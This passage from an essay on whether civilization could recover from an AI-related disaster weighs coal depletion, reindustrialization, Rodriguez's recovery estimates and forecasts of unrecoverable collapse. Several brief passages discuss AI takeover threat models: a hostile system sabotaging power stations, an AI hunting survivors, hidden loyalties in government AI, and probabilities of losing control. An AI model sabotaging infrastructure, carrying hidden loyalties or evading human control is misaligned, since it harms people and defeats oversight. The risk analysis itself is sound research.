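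The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule in 2004: each extension would need a larger majority than the last, rising to 80% of the legislature. After a few months, the government could prolong the emergency only with the support of much of the opposition. South Africa's constitution has a milder version that requires a 60% majority for every extension after the first. When Covid arrived, however, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt find in *State of Emergency* that leaders elsewhere also use executive decrees instead of declaring emergencies, so limits have to cover both.

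Constitutional guarantees are weak protection by themselves. In another chapter, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found that press freedom shrank as much after terrorist attacks in countries whose constitutions protected it as in countries whose constitutions did not. Their finding that liberties return more slowly where leaders gain more power suggests that the powers granted at the start matter most. After the blackout, a legislature might let officials disconnect AI agents and inspect data centers but deny them access to private messages.

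AI would also make emergency powers harder to end. When a law lapses, the government still has the cameras, the stored messages and the models trained on them, so a later leader could quickly restart the surveillance. A sunset clause for AI surveillance would therefore need to require the deletion of the data and models, and let outside inspectors verify it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts test government and military AI for hidden loyalties. Such refusals could partly replace the check that the soldiers in Leipzig provided, as long as officials could not retrain the system.

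Legislators could agree on rules for emergency powers before a disaster. In *Contracting for Catastrophe*, Voigt asks whether everyone who has to live under an emergency constitution could accept it as legitimate. They are more likely to accept it while nobody knows which party will be in power when the emergency comes.

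## Whether a collapsed civilization could reindustrialize with depleted resources

A disaster could be too severe for emergency rule, leaving no government able to enforce anything, no power grid, and no factories making steel or fertilizer. Survivors would have to industrialize again after people had already dug up the most accessible coal, oil and ores. If they couldn't, the collapse would be unrecoverable. The probability of that is part of 1 − *r*, the earlier formula's probability of never recovering.

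### What shallow coal did for the first industrial revolution

Before people used much coal, almost all their energy came from plants. Farm workers ate bread, horses ate hay, and smiths burned charcoal. Making more iron meant growing more trees, and land under trees could not grow wheat. Coal removed this limit, because a mine takes up very little land. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) calls the land that coal saved "ghost acres". By his figures, coal supplied about half the energy of England and Wales in the first decade of the 1700s and 92% in the 1850s.

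England mined about 11.2 million tons of coal a year around 1800. Wrigley estimates that replacing it with wood, cut no faster than it grew back, would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, just over a third of England's 32 million acres.

Other estimates differ a great deal. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, starts from the wood that England's existing woodland supplied and concludes that trees would have had to cover the whole country. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist and the author of *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, estimated a much smaller area. He wrote in a 2015 Aeon essay that a hectare of coppice, woodland cut back to the stumps every 5 to 15 years, yields as much energy in a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal (long extract in Subrealism, *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels*, 2016). At that yield, 9% to 17% of England would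 have been enough.

The estimates disagree about how much wood an acre can produce, and the answer matters more as the economy grows:

| Coal that one acre of woodland replaces each year | Share of England needed to replace its coal around 1800 | Share needed in the 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.35 tons (Warde's estimate) | 100% | About 460% |
| 1 ton (Wrigley's estimate) | About 35% | About 160% |
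| 2 to 4 tons (Dartnell's estimate) | 9–17% | 40–80% |

So a well-managed country might have run the industry of 1800 on wood, but hardly the industry of 1850.

Most early coal supplied heat. By 1700, English brewers, brickmakers, glassmakers, salt boilers and lime burners had largely switched to it. Iron smelters took longer because impurities in coal spoil the metal, so they first had to learn to bake the coal into coke. Steam engines came later still, and Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that they burned only a tenth of England's coal in 1800.

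Shallow coal also made it worthwhile to build inefficient steam engines. The first ones were pumps, and Warde explains that they used so much fuel that they were economical only at coal mines, where fuel was almost free and there was water to pump out. Dartnell doubts that anyone would have kept improving such wasteful machines without cheap coal, and he thinks engineers probably had to master crude steam engines before they could build anything as precise as a car engine. People rebuilding after a collapse would have an advantage, since they would know that good engines were possible and might have some to copy.

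Scholars still disagree about how much coal mattered, as Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) note. Clark and Jacks (2007) conclude that English coal output rose mainly because demand rose, and that it could have risen in the same way at any time before 1760. According to Soft Machines, they also argue that mid-nineteenth-century England could have imported firewood from the Baltic instead. Mokyr, who traces industrialization to Europe's scientific culture, thinks that without coal Britain would have relied more on wind and water. Soft Machines replies to the firewood argument that by the time England could have afforded the imports, coal had already made it rich. This objection is even stronger for a collapsed civilization, which would have no rich trading partners and few ships. Mokyr's point about wind and water applies better to such a civilization than the firewood argument does.

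### Rebuilding without coal

In his essay, Dartnell considers whether a society could industrialize with no fossil fuels at all. Electricity is the easier part. Windmills and waterwheels are medieval machines, and survivors who understood magnets and copper wire could attach generators to them. Old solar panels would also help for a while. Lall (2015), summarizing the essay in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, reports that panels lose about 1% of their output each year, which would leave them at half their original output after about 70 years. Making new ones requires silicon nearly as pure as the silicon in computer chips, so a society would already need advanced industry to produce them.

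Industrial heat would be hard to supply without fossil fuels. Mirrors can concentrate enough sunlight to raise steam, but they can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. In the extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell concludes that there are "few good options but to burn stuff". He may be slightly too pessimistic, since electric furnaces can melt scrap steel and Norwegian factories made fertilizer with hydroelectric power early in the twentieth century. But those factories used turbines and cables made in a world that burned coal.

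The best fuel would be charcoal, which people make by heating wood with little air. Dartnell's main evidence that it could support heavy industry comes from Brazil, where companies plant fast-growing eucalyptus, turn it into charcoal and use it in blast furnaces to make pig iron, the raw material for steel. *Green steelmaking*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how charcoal can replace some of the coal and coke in modern plants with little change to the process. It can't simply replace all of it, partly because charcoal crumbles under the weight of ore in a very tall furnace.

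Brazil shows that iron can be made with charcoal on an industrial scale, but it does so in an economy with diesel trucks, chainsaws and factory-made fertilizer. The historian Warren Dean argued that São Paulo industrialized largely on wood and charcoal in the first half of the twentieth century. Brannstrom found this broadly accurate but thought Dean had underestimated how much fossil fuel the factories used. No country has fully industrialized without coal or oil.

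Asked whether a collapsed civilization could reindustrialize with depleted resources, Dartnell answers "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", as quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. He thinks the most likely places are parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have fast rivers and large forests, and that the population would have to stay fairly small.

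A collapse would create some of these conditions by itself. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell pointed out that if most people had died, forests would grow back over the fields within a decade or two, so survivors would have plenty of wood. Wood would become scarce again as the population grew. He said a similar shortage had occurred in Elizabethan England, where people had cut down the forests near towns and rising wood prices pushed them toward coal.

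Warde disagrees with that history. He argues that England's supply of firewood grew slowly until the middle of the eighteenth century, and that people switched to coal because it was cheaper to produce and transport than wood. If he is right, the English had not yet reached the limits of wood when they switched, and a second industrial society might get further on wood than Dartnell's account suggests before running short of land.

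### How much coal is left

Dartnell wrote the essay as a thought experiment about a world that, unlike ours, has no accessible coal. He told 80,000 Hours that people have used up most of the easily accessible oil, but that plenty of coal can still be mined from open pits, some of it close to the surface in China and Russia. He was more worried about a collapse one or two centuries from now, or about survivors who lived far from a mine.

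Companies could profitably extract a little over a trillion tonnes of coal with present methods. The world mines roughly 9 billion tonnes a year, slightly under 1% of these reserves. Much of the remaining coal is too deep for open-pit mining. In the United States, which has the largest reserves, roughly 30% of the minable coal is close enough to the surface. But a new industrial society would need very little at first. If survivors could reach only a tenth of the world's reserves, they would have about 100 billion tonnes, enough to supply Britain at its 1850s rate of use for more than 1,300 years.

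The rate of coal use could still rise. *Coal Not Cold*, Turver's commentary in favor of more British coal mining, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and several other Asian countries that turned to coal in 2026 after the Iran war cut their gas supplies.

A single surface mine can now produce more coal in a year than Britain did at the height of its industrial revolution. Luisa Rodriguez, in a study of recovery supervised by Dartnell, gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the world's largest coal mine, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018. Rodriguez says this was double Britain's output in 1850. By Wrigley's figures, it was double England's annual output in the 1850s, but only about a third more than the 74 million tons mined in all of Britain.

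The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because North Antelope Rochelle depends on giant excavators to remove the rock above the coal and long trains to carry it away. Survivors with picks and carts could work only the exposed edges of the seam. According to Soft Machines, carting coal more than a few miles overland was usually uneconomic in early modern England, which is why industry grew up beside the coalfields, and London depended on coal brought by sea from the Tyne. A useful deposit would have to be shallow and close to farmland or navigable water. Totals of world reserves don't measure how much coal meets those conditions, and miners generally took the best-placed coal first.

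### Buying coal mines to leave them unworked

MacAskill has argued that saving coal for survivors of a collapse is another reason, besides climate change, to stop burning it. At an effective altruism conference, he proposed buying a coal mine and closing it. Halstead spent about 50 hours on the idea, spoke to more than ten experts, and advised against it in *Should we buy coal mines?* (2022).

Buying coal mines to keep the coal in the ground would be expensive. One American mine was for sale at $7.8 million, but a buyer would also have to restore the land and compensate the owner for lost commission on the coal, which would bring the total above $100 million. For North Antelope Rochelle, the total would be at least $6 billion. Leasing rules are another obstacle. More than a third of American coal is on federal land, where a company loses its lease if it doesn't work the mine. Australian states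 choose who gets a lease, and Halstead thought they would be very unlikely to choose an environmentalist.

Even a successful purchase might save no coal, because American production had been falling for over a decade and much of the coal might have stayed in the ground anyway. Political resistance would be strongest where demand was high enough for a purchase to make a real difference, as in Australia. One reader, who seemed to know the industry, replied that Halstead had priced the wrong mines. An investor could buy a billion tonnes of currently unprofitable coal for between $10 million and $100 million and delay mining for years without saying so. Halstead answered that nobody was likely to mine such coal soon, so buying it would probably have no climate benefit. This answer is weaker if the purpose is to save coal for a collapse in the distant future, because the same deposit might have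 become profitable by then.

Another commenter estimated the benefit of saving coal for survivors. The estimate assumed a 2% chance that civilization collapses late enough for coal to be scarce and a 5% chance that it then never industrializes again, for a combined risk of 0.1%. If doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove a twentieth of that risk, the gain would be 0.005 percentage points. The commenter expected only 5% of minable fuel to remain by then, so saving an extra 1% would be a fifth of a doubling. Coal would be about half of the total, so saving an extra 1% of the world's coal would reduce existential risk by about 0.0005 percentage points, or five in a million, at a cost of around $500 billion.

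By the same method, the commenter thought government spending on clean-energy research would do about twenty times as much good per dollar as buying mines, because each year's progress toward replacing fossil fuels leaves more of them in the ground. The inputs are guesses, but the gap is wide enough that buying mines looks like a poor choice even if several inputs are wrong by a factor of two.

Some people preferred to stockpile coal. A reader of Halstead's post suggested buying already-mined coal and storing it near water, and *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* (2022) proposed a national reserve. A stockpile would also solve the transport problem for people living beside it.

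### What survivors would inherit

Rodriguez considers a much deeper collapse, in which people lose both industry and farming and their descendants have to develop them again. She wrote the study in 2019 and 2020 and published it over two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. The study draws heavily on Dartnell's book, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

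She counts fuel and some minerals as losses. Survivors would need sulfur to make sulfuric acid for fertilizer and batteries, but people have already taken most of it from the volcanic deposits that were easy to reach. Survivors would have to get it by roasting pyrite (fool's gold), a common mineral, and that requires better chemistry.

Metals are different because using iron or copper doesn't destroy the metal. Dartnell pointed out that a ruined skyscraper would still contain its steel a thousand years later, and that even badly corroded metal would be a rich ore. Survivors could melt scrap long before they relearned how to smelt rock. Rodriguez describes a machinist who, in the 1980s, built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Finished parts would save even more time. The first precise metal screw took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor who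 found one in an abandoned workshop could use it to cut more.

Salvaged machinery could light a town, but it couldn't restore a modern economy. People have often repurposed machinery. During the Bosnian War, for example, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. Researchers who attached a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, though that is only a little over half the energy an average American uses.

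Knowledge would survive in books and in people's heads. In 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Farming skills are even more widespread. Rodriguez notes that two billion people already practice subsistence farming, and that Cuba bred oxen to pull plows when it lost Soviet supplies.

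Books have limits, however. As Dartnell noted, they rarely cover how to get from nothing to a modern factory, because they are written for readers who already have suppliers. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore and making the plastic himself. Even with the modern economy around him, he produced a toaster that worked for only thirty seconds. Surviving examples of a technology may not be enough either. People stopped making Roman-style concrete for many centuries, although the Pantheon still stood in Rome.

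Rodriguez expressed these effects as multipliers on the speed of recovery. She guessed that scarcer natural resources and leftover goods would together multiply the speed by between 0.5 and 1.5, and that the leftovers would probably outweigh the shortages. She expected knowledge and a faster-growing population to help more, and surviving institutions and values to help most, though she admits that this last multiplier is the most speculative. She therefore estimated that depleted resources could slow recovery but would be unlikely to prevent it. She was less confident about repeated collapses, since each new civilization would use up more of what remained. Arepo's decay model describes this possibility.

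### Phosphorus and the climate

Industry also needs farmers who grow more food than they eat. With crop rotation, good seed, simple machinery and some fertilizer, Rodriguez estimates that one farm worker could free five people for other work. Survivors could get nitrogen from manure and potassium from wood ash.

Phosphorus would be harder to recover than the steel in ruins, because much of what farmers spread on their fields washes into rivers and lakes. Small farms could use crushed bones, and treating the bones with sulfuric acid would make the phosphorus easier for plants to absorb. Industrial farming would require phosphate rock. Rodriguez rejects claims that the rock is about to run out and thinks it would not seriously limit farming for several centuries. A much smaller population would also need much less of it. Location could still be a problem, since most known reserves are in Morocco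 and Western Sahara, and survivors on other continents would need to restore long-distance trade first.

Climate could be a more serious obstacle. After the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world independently began farming within a few thousand years of one another. Rodriguez reasoned that because farming appeared so often once the climate was mild and stable, survivors in a similar climate should be able to farm again quickly, especially with seeds and books.

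But the same evidence suggests that farming may depend on the climate. When Rodriguez published the study, she added that she had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because of climate change. Emissions might warm the planet so much that farming became far harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Humanity might then remain without industry for millennia. She gave no probability for such extreme warming, and to prevent reindustrialization it would have to make farming difficult nearly everywhere, including in places that are now too cold.

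An AI disaster that ended industrial production would also end most emissions, but it would not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. Survivors would inherit the climate as it was at the time of the collapse, and would make it worse if they rebuilt with coal. Replacing fossil fuels before a disaster would therefore leave survivors both more coal and a better climate.

### A model of repeated collapse

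The astrobiology paper *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates how a civilization might collapse and recover over a thousand years, to find out how often it would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect.

In their model, a civilization has a level of technology *T* and a stock of resources *R*, which starts at *R*₀. In each active year, technology rises by a fixed amount *r* (here a growth rate, not the chance of recovery), and resources fall by a fixed amount *δ*, the depletion rate:

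T(t + 1) = T(t) + r

R(t + 1) = R(t) − δ

The civilization collapses if its resources run out, or at random with probability *h* each year because of hazards such as war, environmental catastrophe or AI misalignment. A collapse cuts technology to a fraction of its former level and sets resources to zero. Both stay at those levels for a recovery period of up to about a century, depending on the scenario. Resources then return to a fraction *r_f* of the original stock, called the recovery fraction, and growth resumes.

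In the Ouroboros scenario, a civilization starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it first collapses after about 615 years. After a 70-year pause, resources recover to 35% of their original level, or 280 units. These last about 215 years, until a second collapse around year 900. After another 70-year pause, the civilization is active for the last 30 years, bringing its active time to about 86% of the millennium, close to the 87% average in the simulations. If resources recovered to 60% instead, the second collapse would come after the thousand years were over.

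Blanco and colleagues ran each of ten scenarios 200 times, and in seven of them the civilization collapsed in every run. When they varied one input at a time, the depletion rate and the recovery fraction generally changed the results most. The hazard rate mattered most only in the Sword of Damocles scenario, which has a 0.5% chance of a random collapse every year, or about 39% per century. They suggest that using resources more slowly may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards.

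Blanco and colleagues write that their values for how deep a collapse goes and how well a civilization recovers are "not based on empirical observation". They chose the values to fit the story behind each scenario, for example by assuming that a centralized government would recover faster than an oligarchy.

The finding also depends partly on how the model is built. The model counts a civilization as active whenever it has any resources left, so the inputs that control resources have a large effect. The fraction of technology that survives a collapse had almost no effect on the results, because technology in the model doesn't help anyone find or save resources. In reality, technology does both, which is the main reason Rodriguez and Dartnell emphasize books so much.

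The model also restores the same fraction of the original resources after every collapse. That suits forests, soils and scrap metal better than coal, which can't be reused once burned. Because no civilization in the model can permanently use up its resources, it can't be used to estimate the chance of an unrecoverable collapse. It is more useful for showing how a slow drain on resources can do as much damage as occasional disasters, and why storing seeds and manuals might be worth the cost.

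### Which AI disasters would go this deep

Coal would matter in this way only if industrial production stopped almost everywhere for decades. Rodriguez suggests that the prospects become much worse once recovery takes longer than a human lifetime, because everyone who had run the old systems would be dead. If one large region kept making steel, machine tools and fertilizer, it could eventually supply the others, so they wouldn't have to industrialize from scratch.

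Most recoverable AI disasters would fall well short of civilizational collapse. The American blackout would kill tens of thousands of people, but every mine would still be there, and most of the engineers would be alive to repair the transformers. A worldwide financial crash would close factories without damaging them.

An engineered pandemic could cause a much deeper collapse and still leave nearly all physical infrastructure intact. If it killed 90% of humanity, more than 800 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century, when Britain was beginning to industrialize. They would have warehouses, quarries, dams and far more scrap than they could use. Their difficulty would be finding enough people with the right skills in the same place.

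A nuclear war that began with a false warning from an AI system would cause crop failures and burn cities, refineries and ports that survivors would need. The worst damage would probably fall on the northern countries that have most of the weapons and much of the world's heavy industry. Australia, Brazil and South Africa have coal, iron ore and steelworks, and might keep some of the steelworks running if they could feed the workers.

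A failed AI takeover is the hardest case to judge. A hostile system might wreck power stations and pipelines deliberately, and frightened people might destroy data centers and anything connected to them, although some of the knowledge needed to build advanced AI would probably survive. Survivors who had depended on AI could also be unable to operate machinery that was still intact. Some mines already use driverless trucks, and AI systems might come to run most mines, refineries and steelworks. Rodriguez's inventory of leftover machines is reassuring only if people can work out how to run them by hand, which is easier with a 1980s truck than with a mine that has never had human drivers.

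## Published estimates of unrecoverable collapse

The earlier formula requires the probability that survivors never rebuild, even with coal, scrap metal and libraries to help them. Few people have tried to estimate it. Rodriguez did the most detailed work, in two studies. The first is about whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. The second is about whether their descendants might go without industry for so long that a natural disaster eventually killed them.

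### Whether the survivors would die out

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) counts civilization as collapsed only if nearly all the world's industrial farming, power, water, transport and government systems fail at once for more than six months. She considers three disasters that might cause this.

In Rodriguez's mildest scenario, half of humanity dies, as might happen in a pandemic, but infrastructure and the climate are undamaged. She doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, because four billion people would remain and some regions would probably keep their power and water running. Dartnell and several academics at Princeton were more pessimistic. If civilization did collapse, the remaining food would feed billions of people for a year at most, and Rodriguez expects fighting over it to cut the population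 to between 10 and 100 million. She still thinks extinction "exceedingly unlikely", because the survivors could live by farming, fishing and hunting.

In a worse scenario, the disaster kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. Almost nobody in the Northern Hemisphere could grow food by ordinary methods, but farming would probably still be possible in places like Australia and New Zealand. Rodriguez thinks extinction is very unlikely in this case too.

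The worst of the three kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 alive. She calls extinction "fairly unlikely" in this case, though with less confidence. Her main worries are that later shocks could be worse than she expects, and that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection until each was too small to sustain itself. She thinks a population needs roughly 100 to 1,000 people to remain viable. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

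Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors would be scattered. If each of *n* groups has a probability *x* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *x*ⁿ. If eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be about 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be 99% likely to die out.

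The result depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others', as she acknowledges. A drought would strike only some groups, but an engineered disease that persisted in animals might eventually reach them all. If there were a 5% chance of a threat that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. An AI system still hunting for survivors would be such a threat, so her conclusions apply only to disasters in which people have already stopped the AI.

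Rodriguez also reports spending only 5 to 10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power systems, and one or two hours on violence between survivors.

### How often an industrial revolution would happen

Her study of stagnation starts with people having gone back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly, but industry is harder to judge because it has begun only once.

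Scholars disagree about what it took to industrialize. Some think a growing population with money to spend was enough, so the Roman Empire or Song China could have industrialized with better luck. Others think it took the abundant resources of an empire, and some think it also took an unusual culture and set of institutions. Rodriguez adds that even if industrialization were fairly easy, we should expect only one independent case. By the eighteenth century, trade was spreading ideas and goods so widely that other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialize on their own.

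She estimates how long a society would take to industrialize by imagining history rerun many times. She assumes that once a society has farming, the conditions for industry are equally likely to arise in any year, so the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. Her best guess is an average wait of 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. Her pessimistic estimate assumes that Britain was lucky and that only 10% of histories would have industrialized as soon as ours did, which gives an average wait of 90,000 years, with a range of 4,400 to 280,000.

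We can't tell from one case which of these is right. Under her assumption, an industrial revolution after about 10,000 years is only four times as likely if the average wait is 10,000 years as if it is 100,000. Someone who already strongly suspected that industrialization was a fluke would have little reason to change their mind. Studying the causes of Britain's industrial revolution may help, but historians disagree about them.

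Survivors would not be starting from scratch, so Rodriguez shortens these times using the multipliers described earlier. She uses 0.5 to 1.5 for resources and leftover goods, 1.1 to 2 for surviving knowledge, 1.1 to 3 for population growth, and 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values. She uses 0.9 to 1 for a possible cultural aversion to technology, since she doubts that every group of survivors would reject technology for centuries. She writes in a footnote that she added the multipliers, but her overall range of about 3 to 90 comes from multiplying them.

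Dividing the average waits by that range gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. In her 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, she was more optimistic, estimating a couple of thousand years at most. One reader of the study thought 200 years would be enough, with survivors taking about a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to copy the machines lying around them.

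She has the least confidence in the largest multiplier, which is for help from surviving institutions and values. Without it, the overall range would be only about 0.5 to 9, and the longest recovery time would rise from 33,000 years to about 165,000.

### Recovery before a natural extinction

In Rodriguez's calculation, recovery fails only if an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural event kills everyone first. She takes the yearly risk of this from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who asked how high the risk could be before humanity's long survival became very unlikely. From the survival record of the genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, they concluded that the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

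Let *T* be the average time to recovery in years. If recovery and extinction each have a constant chance of happening in any year, the chance that recovery comes first is:

870,000 / (870,000 + *T*)

This reproduces her published range of 97% to 99.99%. The upper figure corresponds to a recovery time of about 100 years, and the lower to 30,000 years, which is 90,000 divided by her rounded multiplier of 3. With the 33,000 years she gives in the text, the result is 96.3%, whether that is the exact recovery time or the average.

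The answer changes much more if the yearly risk is higher:

| Average time to recover | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 95.9% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 72.5% | 30% |
| 165,000 years | 84% | 35% | 8% |

With ten times the yearly risk, the chance of recovery in the pessimistic case falls from about 96% to under 73%. The risk of 1 in 87,000 is the limit that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall thought likely when they used only the 200,000-year record of our own species. The longer record of our genus may be too reassuring, because the genus survived while species within it, such as the Neanderthals, died out. The last column uses the paper's most cautious limit, which Rodriguez also tried. That limit is almost certainly too high for natural dangers, since at that rate our species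 would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

All three estimates are upper limits on the risk to people as widespread as our ancestors, so the true natural risk could be much lower. But survivors of a modern disaster might be fewer, and might live with engineered diseases or a damaged climate that our ancestors never faced. The calculation also leaves out dangers that people create for themselves while rebuilding industry.

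It also assumes that people always recover eventually if they survive long enough. A 5% chance that something made recovery impossible would lower the 96.3% to about 91.5%. When Rodriguez published the study in 2022, she called it outdated, and by then she thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of the climate risk described earlier. She did not give a new figure to replace the range of 97% to 99.99%, which she considered too optimistic.

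### The judgments of MacAskill, Ord and others

MacAskill reached a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even if a disaster killed 99.9% of people and left eight million. His figure is a judgment informed by research, and it isn't independent of Rodriguez's, because the Forethought Foundation funded both of her studies and MacAskill gave her guidance on the larger project.

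A reader of Rodriguez's stagnation study put the loss of humanity's long-term potential from such disasters at around 10%. The reader was counting a broader kind of loss, which included cases where people recovered their technology but had worse values.

Aird (2020) collected Ord's estimates for each cause in a public database. Besides the figures given earlier for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, Ord puts the risk over a century at 1 in 30 for human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, 1 in 50 for other human-made ones, about 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. These figures combine extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from unrecoverable collapse.

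Ord estimates more directly how likely a particular disaster is to be existential when he explains his figure for nuclear war. He thinks there is about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century, and about a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. That 2% is about 200 times Clare's figure for the chance that a great-power war would leave its survivors fatally vulnerable to another disaster, though Ord's figure covers more ways a war could end humanity's potential.

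Other estimates for nuclear war are much higher. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, built a model in which the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of humanity's future by about 0.29% a year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. Over a century at constant risk, these come to roughly 25% and 5%, compared with Ord's 0.1%. Denkenberger estimated the damage from a war using a survey he sent to 31 researchers. Seven answered, including Denkenberger.

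In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published estimates for what they called "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or civilization collapses and never recovers. They put the chance within a century at 0.005% for nuclear war, 0.5% for ecological catastrophe, and between 0 and 10% for AI. According to Aird, they also discussed a general collapse of the global system but thought nobody could estimate its chance of reaching this threshold.

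### Estimates for AI disasters

An entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk, run by Open Philanthropy, is one of the few attempts to estimate how many AI catastrophes people could recover from. It assumes that people develop AGI by 2070 and puts the chance of an AGI-related catastrophe at 26%, based on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus and a published model of when AGI might arrive. It then lays out a tree of scenarios that differ in the intensity of competition, the speed of AI progress, whether there are one or several powerful systems, and whether those systems are aligned. For each scenario, it gives subjective estimates of how likely people are to lose control of the AI and how likely they are to recover.

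| Type of catastrophe | Unrecoverable | Recoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of the AI | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| People keep control, as in deliberate misuse | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| All AGI-related catastrophes | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

By these figures, 55% of the catastrophes would be recoverable. The essay also uses a separate set of numbers to illustrate the idea. It splits the 26% into 10% unrecoverable and 16% recoverable, then supposes that loss of control caused either eight or five of the ten unrecoverable percentage points. The essay describes these figures as contrived, and they are not estimates.

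The 11.7% estimate is weak. The writers treated "unrecoverable" as another word for existential, so the estimate includes extinction and permanent loss of control as well as collapse. Their high figure for disasters without loss of control comes partly from engineered pandemics. They thought that killing 95% of humanity would end civilization, because survivors couldn't reach the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery. Rodriguez thinks survivors could still mine plenty of coal. If she is right, some of the pandemics that the essay counts as unrecoverable are recoverable. One of the writers later said that they should have talked to researchers instead of relying on published work.

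The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took a different approach. From June to October 2022, it asked experts on particular risks, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions, for the chances of various disasters. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median forecasts for 2100 behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

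| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Catastrophe from any cause | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 9% | 1% |
| Experts | 12% | 3% | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters' probability of AI extinction was about 18% of their probability of AI catastrophe, and for the experts the ratio was 25%. Both groups therefore thought that an AI catastrophe would most likely leave survivors. For nuclear war, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of extinction, a ratio of about 2%. They evidently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone.

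The gap between the two figures includes worlds in which some people survive but never rebuild, or live permanently under AI control, so it is not an estimate of recoverable disasters. The ratios are only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed its views much during four months of discussion, though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so its AI forecasts are old.

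The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up from 2023 that did cover collapse, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. Its definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with both groups giving at least a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

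Most newer forecasts are again about the number of deaths. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, the average Metaculus forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Such an average can be far above the typical forecast. In July 2019, the average on a similar Metaculus question was 8%, but the median was 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The survey also covered smaller AI disasters, cybercrime and the decline of democracies, but not whether survivors would recover.

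Estimates of the probability of "doom" by well-known AI researchers range from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many of these estimates have no time limit, and that some refer to extinction while others include permanent disempowerment.

### Why the figures can't be combined

| Source | Date | Event assumed | Outcome estimated | Figure | Method |
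|---|---|---|---|---|---|
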